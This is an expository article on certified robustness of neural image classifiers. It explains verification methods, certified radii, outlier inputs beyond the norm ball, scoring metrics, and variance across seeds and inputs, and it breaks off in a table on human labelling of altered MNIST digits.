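# Outlier Inputs as a Test of Certified Robustness in Neural Networks

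## What a robustness certificate guarantees, and what an outlier input is

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network assigns the same class to every input within a stated distance of a particular input. Researchers developed certificates because an attacker can usually make an image classifier misclassify a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Many other defences against such alterations exist, but most failed once somebody designed a stronger attack. A certificate holds against every attack within the stated distance, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

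The certified distance is small, and many of the inputs a network receives in use lie outside it. Such inputs, called outliers, include images taken in fading light or through a dirty lens, and pictures users upload of things for which the network has no class. Researchers test certified networks on outliers to find out how far the protection extends and whether a certificate can mislead the people who rely on it.

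### Classifiers, adversarial examples and norm balls

An image classifier receives an image as a list $x$ of $n$ numbers. For a colour image, each number is the brightness of one colour at one pixel. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A 32 × 32 pixel image in three colours has 3,072 values. The network computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$, and its prediction $F(x)$ is the class with the highest score. Many networks in this field are ReLU networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

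An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that is close to $x$ and looks the same to a person, but that the network assigns to a different class. Distance is usually measured with an ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm gives the Euclidean distance, and the ℓ∞ norm gives the largest change to any single value. The inputs within distance $r$ of $x$ form a norm ball of radius $r$. In two dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square.

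The two norms permit quite different changes. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains every image made by moving any or all of the values up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps. An ℓ2 ball limits the combined size of the changes, so the more values change, the less each can change on average. An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows a change of 255 steps to one value, 80 steps to each of ten values, 25 to each of a hundred, or 8 to each of a thousand (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

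### The certificate

Let $c = F(x)$ be the class that the network predicts for $x$. A certificate of radius $r$ at $x$ is a proof that

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_p \le r} \big( f_c(x') - f_j(x') \big) > 0 \quad \text{for every class } j \neq c.$$

The expression in brackets is the lead of class $c$ over a rival class $j$. If the smallest lead in the ball is positive for every rival, the prediction is $c$ throughout the ball, and the ball is a certified region.

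In this definition, $c$ is the class the network predicts, not the true class of $x$, so an input that the network misclassifies can also have a certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. They point out that a classifier that always predicts the same class would have a certificate at every point.

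Much of the literature, including the survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), obscures this by writing the formula with the true label $y$ in place of $c$. This is harmless on a test set with known labels, where it combines the check that the prediction is right with the check that it is stable. Once a network is in use, nobody has the label, so anyone computing a certificate can only compute it for $c$.

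The certified radius of an input is the largest $r$ for which a given method can complete the proof. The true distance to the nearest input with another prediction is at least $r$ and may be much larger, because most methods are conservative. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the method proves a radius of at least $r$, so a certificate for a wrong prediction does not count.

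The idea of a verified region goes back to early work that applied the tools of formal software verification to neural networks. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) start with a region around an image $x$ and assume that a person would see no difference between its points, so they all have the same true class. The user specifies the region, for instance by giving a small diameter in some norm. The network is safe at $x$ if it predicts the same class everywhere in the region. Pixels take only finitely many values, which makes an exhaustive search possible, and Huang and colleagues carried this search through the network layer by layer. They had in mind changes such as scratches, bad weather and new camera angles, as well as deliberate attacks.

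Certified robustness combines a proof about the network's behaviour within a region of inputs with an unproven assumption that people would see every image in that region as the same class. The assumption fails if the region is large enough to include images of another class, and it is narrower than necessary if people would still recognise the object far outside the region. Outlier tests mostly probe the gap between the small region the proof covers and the much larger set of images with the same meaning.

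### Ways to obtain a certificate

The most direct way is to check the inequality with an exact solver. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The conditions here are that $x'$ lies in the ball, that the values in each layer follow from those in the layer before, and that some rival class scores at least as high as $c$. A proof that no solution exists is the certificate. If the solver finds a solution, it is an input at which the prediction can change.

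Mixed-integer programming, a branch of optimisation, does the same job by giving each ReLU unit a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. With all of these variables fixed, the network is a linear function and the problem is easy, but $N$ units have up to $2^N$ activity patterns. The problem is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods in 2019 could handle networks of up to about 100,000 activations. Current verifiers use branch and bound. They compute a quick bound first and split a unit into its active and inactive cases only where that bound is inconclusive.

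Interval bound propagation is a cheap bound of this sort. It begins with the lowest and highest value that each input number can take, $x - \epsilon$ and $x + \epsilon$ for an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\epsilon$, and pushes both ends through the network. If a layer computes $Wz + b$ and its inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, its outputs lie between

$$l' = W^{+} l + W^{-} u + b \quad \text{and} \quad u' = W^{+} u + W^{-} l + b,$$

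where $W^{+}$ keeps the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. A ReLU then replaces any negative end by zero. At the last layer the certificate exists if the lowest possible score of $c$ is higher than the highest possible score of every other class.

These intervals always contain the true values, but they can be very wide. The calculation treats each unit in a layer as if it could reach its extreme independently, though there may be no single input that brings all of them to their extremes at once, and the intervals become looser with each layer. So when certification fails, either the ball contains an input with a different prediction or the bound is too loose to rule one out. Tighter linear relaxations bound each unit above and below by linear functions of earlier values, which preserves some of the dependence between units. The computation they require grows with the cube of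 the layer width, compared with the square for intervals.

In certified training, engineers include such a bound in the quantity that training minimises, so that the finished network is easy to certify. Surprisingly, tighter bounds did worse here than intervals for a long time. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the interval bound being relatively smooth and therefore easier to optimise.

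A Lipschitz bound applies to the whole network. Suppose a two-class network predicts by the sign of a single score $f(x)$, and the score can change by at most $K$ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The input must then move at least $|f(x)|/K$ before the score reaches zero, so $|f(x)|/K$ is a certified radius. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid $K$, but for ordinary networks it is too large to be useful. Designers therefore build layers that cannot stretch distances, for example from orthogonal matrices, which preserve length exactly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, explains that certifying an input then takes one forward pass, the same as a prediction.

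Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's insides. It turns a base classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$: add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of $x$, record which class $f$ predicts, repeat this many times, and let $g(x)$ be the most frequent class. Suppose that $f$ returns the top class with probability at least $p_A$ under the noise and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ then gives the same prediction everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

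$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two normal values are about 1.28 and −1.28. Their difference is 2.56, and a quarter of that is 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst case when $x$ is shifted by a vector $\delta$. Among all base classifiers that return the top class with probability $p_A$ at $x$, the one least likely to return it at $x + \delta$ has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its probability for the top class at the new point is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. In the example, a shift of 0.5 could lower the probability from 0.9 to about 0.61, and a shift of 0.64 could lower it to one half, where the top class no longer has a majority. Because a classifier with this boundary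 could exist, no larger radius can be proved from the two probabilities alone.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so in practice it is estimated from samples, which limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all $n$ noisy copies receive the same class, the best lower bound at confidence $1 - \alpha$ is $p_A \ge \alpha^{1/n}$. With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the settings that Cohen and colleagues used, this bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Taking ten times as many samples raises the radius to only about $4.3\sigma$. This limit applies even to a classifier that returns the same class for every input, whose true radius is infinite.

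A larger $\sigma$ raises the largest radius that can be certified, but it also adds more noise to the image and lowers accuracy. The guarantee is also probabilistic. With $\alpha = 0.001$, there is up to a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is wrong.

### How large certified radii are today

Most published results are for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current leaders for the ℓ2 norm. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled a Lipschitz network to two billion parameters and improved on earlier Lipschitz results for both datasets.

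For the ℓ∞ norm, the best ReLU networks come from certified training that combines interval bounds with adversarial examples. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, also train the certified network to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", a network that resists attacks well but is hard to certify. De Palma trains the certified network to imitate a teacher's internal features instead.

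| Dataset | Norm and radius | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | Melis and colleagues |
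| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% | Melis and colleagues, for the earlier SortNet |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% | De Palma |

The CIFAR-10 figures for ℓ2 depend on extra synthetic training images. The largest network that Hu and colleagues trained without them reached 73.2% and 43.3% at the same two radii. For ImageNet, they trained a separate network for each radius, and the one for radius 1 had an ordinary accuracy 16 points lower than the other.

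Smoothing still does better at that radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of a sample of 500 ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, compared with 22.4% for the newest Lipschitz network, though their guarantee was probabilistic and each image took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. Later smoothing methods first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces a remaining weakness to the diffusion model's errors in estimating the noise, trains the classifier to withstand those errors, and reports the best ℓ2 results up to then on both datasets.

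Progress on ReLU networks has nearly stopped at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Plain interval training certifies 35.3% of CIFAR-10, and the method of Melis and colleagues certifies 35.8%. SortNet has the best result at this radius, but it is a Lipschitz network of a special design. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at 8/255.

A network can resist attacks and still have low certified accuracy. One of De Palma's teacher networks classified 73% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a strong battery of attacks at 2/255, yet a verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500. The student network it helped to train classified slightly fewer images correctly under attack, about 71%, but the verifier certified 64% of the same 500. Some of the teacher's uncertified images may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed. But the two networks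 resisted the attacks about equally well, so such a large gap in certified accuracy must come mostly from how easy each network is to verify.

### Three kinds of outlier input

The word "outlier" covers three situations, which differ in how the input relates to the certified region.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a source other than the training data and often belongs to none of the network's classes. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits that is given a photograph of a shoe has ten possible outputs, all of them wrong. No certificate around a digit covers the shoe. Melis and colleagues certify 94% of the digits in the standard MNIST test set at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, which is large for this field, but changing each pixel by at most three tenths of the brightness range cannot turn a black background into a bright shoe. However, one can also compute a certificate centred on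 the shoe itself, and it is mathematically possible for this to succeed.

Other inputs are ordinary images changed enough to leave the certified region around the original, but without any change of meaning. For example, a photograph of a car still shows a car if it is darkened evenly, as if a cloud had crossed the sun. Such a change is large in the ℓ2 norm because small differences add up over the whole picture. Lowering all $n$ values by $\delta$ moves the image a distance of $\delta\sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, a change of two brightness steps out of 255 gives a distance of 0.43, just outside the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, a single step gives 1.5. In the ℓ∞ norm the distance is only $\delta$, but a cloud can easily darken an image by dozens of steps, which is well outside a radius of 8/255.

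The remaining case is an image in which a few values are extreme and the rest are unchanged. If a faulty sensor turns five pixels of a street scene pure black or white, a person will hardly notice. Even one such pixel can make the ℓ∞ distance large, because a mid-grey pixel that turns black changes by about 128/255, sixteen times the radius of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance depends on how many pixels change. Turning one mid-grey colour pixel white gives a distance of about 0.87, which is within a radius of 1, but turning five white gives about 1.9.

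The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. A photograph that is gradually darkened keeps its meaning for a while, but at some point before it is entirely black, it becomes unlike anything in the training data.

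## Why tests go beyond the norm ball, and how results are scored

An outlier beyond the certified region cannot refute the certificate. If a network misclassifies a darkened photograph of a car, the proof for the original photograph remains valid, because the darkened one lies outside the region it covers. Such inputs are still worth testing because people take a certificate as a sign that they can trust a prediction, and they use the network in settings where the test set poorly represents the inputs.

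### Certificates for wrong predictions

A certificate is weak evidence that a prediction is right because, according to Theorem 1 of Cullen and colleagues, a certificate of size $\epsilon$ at an input $x$ can belong to the correct class or to an incorrect one. Its existence therefore does not show whether somebody has attacked $x$.

A certificate applies to the class the network predicts, whether or not that class is correct. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph and the network predicts the wrong class. A certificate for the altered photograph is a lower bound on its distance to the nearest other class, which may be the true one, so any correction smaller than that distance leaves the wrong prediction in place. An attacker can deliberately produce a spoofed certificate, which is a valid proof attached to a wrong prediction.

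Cullen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a constant classifier, which returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. With $p_A = 0.75$ and $p_B = 0.25$, the smoothing formula gives a certified radius of about $0.67\sigma$ at every point. On the CIFAR-10 test set, which has the same number of images in each of its ten classes, this classifier would certify every image and misclassify 90% of them. Its certified accuracy of 10% would reveal the problem, but certified accuracy can only be measured on labelled images.

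The theorem shows that a certificate does not guarantee a correct prediction, but it could still be statistical evidence of one. Adversarial examples tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so their certificates may be smaller than those of untouched images. Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic without theoretical backing and conclude that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information. That conclusion seems too strong. If most of the predictions a network certifies on a given kind of data are correct, a certificate is useful evidence for that kind of data, and testers can measure this proportion.

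Certificates can also help an attacker, who can use an image's certified radius to rule out adversarial examples within it and start searching further out. Cullen and colleagues would therefore show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They add that a radius means little without context, since all the other clean images in a dataset might lie within a distance of 2 from a given image, or none might.

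### Attackers and conditions outside the ball

A certificate guarantees that the prediction won't change under attacks within the certified norm and radius, but attackers don't have to stay within those limits. The defender has to stop every harmful input, because an attacker needs only one that works. Slightly rotating or shifting a picture moves edges across pixels, which changes many pixel values by a lot, though a person still sees the same object. An attacker can also use a different norm from the defender to measure the size of a change, and a certificate in one norm covers only part of the ball in another.

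Many outliers occur without an attacker. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review how engineers argue that a vehicle or robot is safe. These arguments and any safety guarantees apply only within the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the engineers designed the system. Developers also often assume that training, test and operational data come from the same distribution.

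A traffic sign detector can fail in several ways. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the network may not have learned it because few training images contain it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because the engineers chose training settings that gave the best overall score. Hodge and colleagues also list more mundane causes, such as a camera that produces blurred images, more fog than the designers expected, or a software module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

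Some of these causes produce covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but the probability $p(y \mid x)$ of each label for a given input stays the same. An example is driving at night with a network trained on daytime images. Covariate shift leaves every certificate valid, but it changes certified accuracy, which is an average over the inputs the testers chose. If a verifier certifies correct predictions for 70% of daytime images and 30% of night images, certified accuracy is 70% on a daytime test set but 50% for a car that drives equally by day and by night.

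### What standards and regulators ask for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a series on the robustness of neural networks. Its technical report, ISO/IEC (2021), covers both formal methods for proving the largest region in which a network is stable and empirical methods such as field trials and benchmarking. The standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC (2023), gives the example of a proof that a network still recognises a particular car when the image is rotated by up to 5 degrees. It warns that such a guarantee does not extend to other images in the dataset.

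The standard therefore requires developers to define a domain, the set of possible inputs, by measurable attributes. For a system that detects faces, these might be a minimum size of 40 × 40 pixels and at least 70% of the face visible. A stability criterion then establishes whether the network's output stays the same throughout a specified domain, which is a broader claim than stability on the training or validation images. The developer also needs to know in advance what the output should be, which is impossible for an image that belongs to no class.

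The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explicitly asks for outlier tests. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates stability from robustness. To show stability, an applicant tests the trained model against fluctuations such as sensor noise across the whole operational design domain, including edge cases. To show robustness, the applicant tests it in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, and should also consider out-of-distribution and adversarial test cases. The applicant repeats the out-of-distribution tests after engineers convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft.

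EASA regards formal methods as a promising way to meet the robustness objective but says they are currently "limited to local evaluations". It suggests a second use for them, in which an optimiser searches for inputs on which the model fails and engineers add these to the training data.

The concept paper is preliminary guidance. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the public had three months to comment, and the agency planned a second proposal for 2026.

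### Objections to the criticism

Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may amount to "security theater", since users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other precautions. They discuss the reply that partial protection is better than none. A certificate rules out a whole family of attacks, which no patch against a known attack does. Defenders of certification can also say that researchers already state the norm and radius with their results, and that their readers are specialists who know what these mean. Cullen and colleagues answer that people without technical training will also rely on deployed systems, and are likely to overestimate a guarantee if nobody explains its scope.

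Another objection to tests with out-of-distribution inputs is that they can count an answer as an error when the network had no correct option. A digit classifier shown a photograph of a shoe, for example, has to output a digit because its designers gave it no other choice.

These objections are sound as a defence of the mathematics, since a proof for one norm ball is no worse for not covering another. But an outlier test covers the whole system that uses the certificate, and an operator may reasonably want to know whether that system would act on a digit prediction for an image of a shoe. The shoe example does show that a wrong prediction cannot be the criterion of failure for every outlier.

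### What counts as a failure

If a large change to an ordinary image preserves its meaning, the true class is known, and any other prediction is a failure. The same holds when a few pixels take extreme values but a person can still recognise the object. If the change is so large that people disagree about what the image shows, there is no right answer, and testers should leave the image out.

If an image has no right class, the system should reject it or at least report low confidence. Confidence usually means the largest of the probabilities

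$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

that one can calculate from the network's scores. For ten classes it lies between 0.1, when all scores are equal, and 1. A digit classifier that assigns a shoe to class 7 with a confidence of 0.12 has done about as well as it can. If its confidence is 0.99 and nothing rejects the image, the system has failed.

A system that rejects every input never misclassifies anything but is useless, so tests also have to count how many ordinary inputs the system rejects. Rejecting a recognisable but darkened car is a milder failure than classifying it as a frog, though the rejection may still matter in a moving vehicle.

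A misleading certificate is a failure for any kind of outlier. For an image with a right class, a certificate misleads when the prediction is wrong, and the input counts as certified incorrect. For an image without one, any certificate misleads if the system treats certificates as a reason to accept a prediction, and is harmless otherwise.

A test shows that a certificate is false only if the prediction changes for an input inside the certified region. Rounding errors can cause this even for methods that are exact in theory. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a benchmark aimed at such errors, on which 3% of verification tools' verdicts were incorrect.

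### Scores for certificates

Suppose that a network classifies 100 test images, 80 of them correctly and 20 wrongly. A verifier tries to certify each prediction at several ℓ∞ radii. These are invented results:

| Radius (brightness steps out of 255) | Correct and certified | Wrong and certified | Share of the 80 correct | Share of the 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
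| 1 | 76 | 12 | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | 60 | 5 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Franco, Lorenz and colleagues define four ratios for such a table in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*. The certified correct ratio, which is the ordinary certified accuracy, is the share of all images that are both correctly classified and certified. At radius 2 it is 60%. The certified incorrect ratio is the share that are misclassified but certified, here 5%. The last two columns give the true positive rate, which divides the 60 certified correct images by all 80 correct predictions, and the false positive rate, which divides the 5 certified incorrect images by all 20 wrong predictions.

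In this example, requiring a certificate at radius 2 lowers the error rate from 20% to about 8% (5 of 65), but it also discards 20 correct predictions. Certified accuracy does not show the five certified errors, so reporting it alone cannot address the criticism by Cullen and colleagues.

Any single radius is an arbitrary choice, so one can instead plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all radii and measure the area under the curve (AUC). Joining the example's five points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.81. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs, and the correct prediction has the larger radius in 1,300 of them, counting each tie as half a pair. If certified radii were unrelated to correctness, the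 AUC would be 0.5.

The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, is one point on the curve. It is the share of wrong predictions the system accepts when it must accept 95% of the correct ones. In the example, this happens at radius 1, where the system accepts 12 of the 20 wrong predictions. FPR95 is therefore 60%, even though the AUC is 0.81.

Franco and colleagues use the same scores to test whether certificates separate in-distribution images from out-of-distribution ones. Here, a true positive is a certified in-distribution image, and a false positive is a certified outlier. If the invented table described 80 traffic signs and 20 photographs of other things, its AUC would again be 0.81. An AUC below 0.5 would mean that outliers tend to have larger certified radii than in-distribution images.

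Computing the full curve takes a long time. In the outlier experiments, Franco and colleagues defined 4,000 radii and restricted the verifier to the first 1,000 test images. On their largest network, certifying 1,000 images took about 20 minutes for a single radius, so checking all 4,000 radii one at a time would take about 55 days.

### Clean, attacked and guaranteed AUC

Another common score for outlier detection, besides the certified radius, is the network's confidence, on the assumption that a network is less confident about unfamiliar images. An attacker may then alter an outlier slightly to raise the network's confidence and get the image accepted. Researchers who certify such detectors compare three versions of the AUC, all computed with the in-distribution images unchanged.

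Clean AUC uses the confidence $s(z)$ of each outlier $z$ as it is. Attacked AUC uses the highest confidence that an attack can find within distance $\epsilon$ of $z$. Guaranteed AUC uses a proven upper bound $u(z)$ on the confidence anywhere in that ball, which interval bound propagation can supply. If the attack finds $z'$ and keeps the original whenever it finds nothing better, then

$$s(z) \le s(z') \le \max_{\|v - z\|_p \le \epsilon} s(v) \le u(z).$$

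Higher scores for the outliers can only lower the AUC, so guaranteed AUC is at most attacked AUC, which is at most clean AUC. The AUC under the strongest possible attack lies between the guaranteed and attacked values.

For example, a traffic sign might have a confidence of 0.9 and an outlier a clean confidence of 0.3. An attack raises the outlier's confidence to 0.7, and its proven upper bound is 0.95. The sign ranks above the outlier on clean images and under attack, but not when the outlier is scored by its proven bound. If the sign ranked higher in 1,440 of 1,600 pairs on clean images, 1,120 under attack and 640 with the proven bounds, the three AUCs would be 90%, 70% and 40%. A stronger attack could lower the 70% and a tighter bound could raise the 40%, so a wide gap between them leaves the detector's true robustness unknown.

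### Variation between training runs

Two networks can differ in certified accuracy by chance. Training starts from random weights and presents the images in a random order, and a number called the seed sets both. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on the MNIST digits, changing only the seed, and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set. They then ran a leading verifier for up to five minutes on each of the first 100 test images.

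The ten networks had almost identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the verifier certified 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. The standard deviation was 22.3 points at radius 0.006 and 20.5 at 0.008. On a second task, detecting frost in images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points depending on the radius.

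Le and Cao compared these figures with the gains reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, including the one on LipNeXt. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and none of the papers included confidence intervals. They concluded that many published improvements are unconvincing.

The warning is fair, but it compares different kinds of networks. Le and Cao trained theirs with an ordinary loss, while most of the published gains come from networks designed or trained to be easy to certify. Certified training on MNIST reaches radii more than forty times 0.007. Networks made to be easy to certify may vary much less between seeds, but Le and Cao did not measure them.

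The choice of radius also exaggerates the spread. The average share certified fell from 82% at radius 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, so most images must have had provable radii close to 0.007. In that range, a small change in the typical radius changes whether many images are certified. Suppose the logarithms of a network's certified radii follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the median radius is 0.007. The network then certifies 50% of images at radius 0.007, while a second network whose radii are all 10% larger certifies 83%. Results at several radii would show that the two networks are not very different.

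Choosing the best-scoring seed does not solve the problem. Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, so the differences between networks were real. For the Mars images it fell as low as 0.31, which suggests that much of the spread came from the particular images in each half.

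A certificate for a given network is valid whatever the seed, but variation between seeds matters when a test compares two training methods. With ten networks per method and a standard deviation of 28.9 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 13 points, so a gap of less than roughly 26 points could easily be due to chance. With the largest spread on the Mars task, the threshold would be about 11 points. In its concept paper, EASA already asks applicants to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm and names random initialisation as a possible source of instability.

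### Variation between inputs

The certified radius also varies from image to image within the same network. Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured this in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, using an exact verifier on correctly classified images. For each image they estimated the critical $\epsilon$, the largest ℓ∞ radius at which the prediction provably stays correct. They used a form of binary search, trying larger radii after a proof succeeded and smaller ones after it failed. Ordinary binary search needs 12 steps to locate a value among 4,000 candidates. Their version checks several radii in parallel and cancels queries that an earlier answer makes unnecessary.

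For 11 of 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal curve. This distribution has a long tail of images with unusually large radii, which pull the average above the radius of a typical image. Most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained with adversarial examples did not follow this pattern. For some networks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, exact verification required too much computation to give precise distributions.

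The distributions of critical $\epsilon$ for training and test images did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about new images from the same source but is not evidence about images from other sources. Bosman and colleagues also found that an image with a large critical $\epsilon$ in one network tends to have a large one in others, though the correlation was weaker for test images and had clear exceptions.

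An outlier test should therefore use the same images for every network it compares, since otherwise one network may get easier images. It also needs enough images, because small samples give wide confidence intervals. In the invented table, the certified incorrect ratio of 5% is based on five images, and its 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 11%. The false positive rate of 25% is based on the 20 wrong predictions, and its interval is 9% to 49%.

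## Outliers and errors inside the certified region

Researchers usually prove robustness over a norm ball because a centre and a radius are enough to define it. But the ball around a photograph only roughly matches the set of images that show the same thing. It contains images that no camera would produce, and if it is large it can contain images of another class. Neither kind of image makes a certificate false, but a rounding error or a bug in the verification software can.

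### Images that no camera would produce

In an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image, each of the image's 3,072 values can take 17 different values, provided none is within 8 steps of 0 or 255. The ball then contains $17^{3072}$ images, a number with 3,780 digits. Only 17 of these are the original or evenly brightened or darkened copies of it. Nearly all the others look like the original with added grain. The average brightness of an image picked at random from the ball typically differs from the original's by less than a tenth of a step, though an even darkening can lower it by 8 steps.

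Grain occurs naturally in photos taken in dim light, but an adversarial example needs a particular pattern of grain that fits the network's weights. A linear score shows how unusual that pattern is. Suppose the lead of the predicted class over its rival is $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, and all $n$ weights have the same size $w$. Moving every input value by $\epsilon$ in the least favourable direction lowers the lead by $n\epsilon w$. If the values move independently and uniformly at random between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, most of the changes cancel, and the lead changes with a standard deviation of only $\epsilon w\sqrt{n/3}$. The worst pattern therefore lowers the lead by $\sqrt{3n}$ times this standard deviation, which is 96 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

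A certificate has to cover even the worst pattern, so a single misclassified image in the ball rules it out. This happens often, even to networks trained for certification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe several such networks and the results of running α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, for up to 1,000 seconds on each test image. One network for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 classified 83.5% of the images correctly. The verifier certified 66.0% and ran out of time on 6.6%, so it must have found a misclassified image in the ball for the remaining 10.9%. The same calculation for a network at radius 8/255 gives 20.4%.

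Whether these images matter depends on who supplies the input. Someone who uploads a file can set every pixel value exactly, so it makes no difference whether a camera could have taken the picture. If the network receives images straight from a camera, an attacker can only change the scene and would struggle to control each pixel to within a few steps. An engineer who trusts the camera could reasonably consider the norm ball too strict.

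### Images of another class

A large ball has a different problem, because it can contain images whose correct label has changed. In one example from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. A network robust to changes of this size still predicts 3. Tramèr and colleagues call an altered image an invariance adversarial example when people assign it to a new class but the network's prediction stays the same.

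Let $O(x)$ be the class that people assign to $x$. The distance from $x$ to the nearest image of another class is

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \neq O(x)\},$$

where images that people cannot label do not count. If the network classifies $x$ correctly and has a certificate with a radius larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, the certificate covers at least one image that the network provably misclassifies. With a smaller radius this cannot happen, but the ball leaves out images of the same class that lie further away, such as a darkened copy.

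A better measure of distance would place every image of the same class closer to $x$ than any image of another class. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification problem. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

Certified radii on MNIST are already large enough to include images with much less contrast than the original digits. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the ball around every digit contains the same uniformly grey image, so no classifier can be certified at that radius on two digits that it assigns to different classes. At a smaller radius $\epsilon$, the contrast between a white stroke and the black background can fall from 1 to as low as $1 - 2\epsilon$, which is 0.4 at radius 0.3 and 0.2 at radius 0.4.

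Tramèr and colleagues tested how people label altered versions of 100 images drawn at random from the MNIST test set. For each image, their algorithm searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts that do not affect meaning, and used it as a guide for altering the original within the permitted radius. They also made some examples by hand. They asked a group of people to label the results and counted an example as successful if more than 70% agreed on a class other than the original.

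| ℓ∞ radius | Successful, automated | Successful, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

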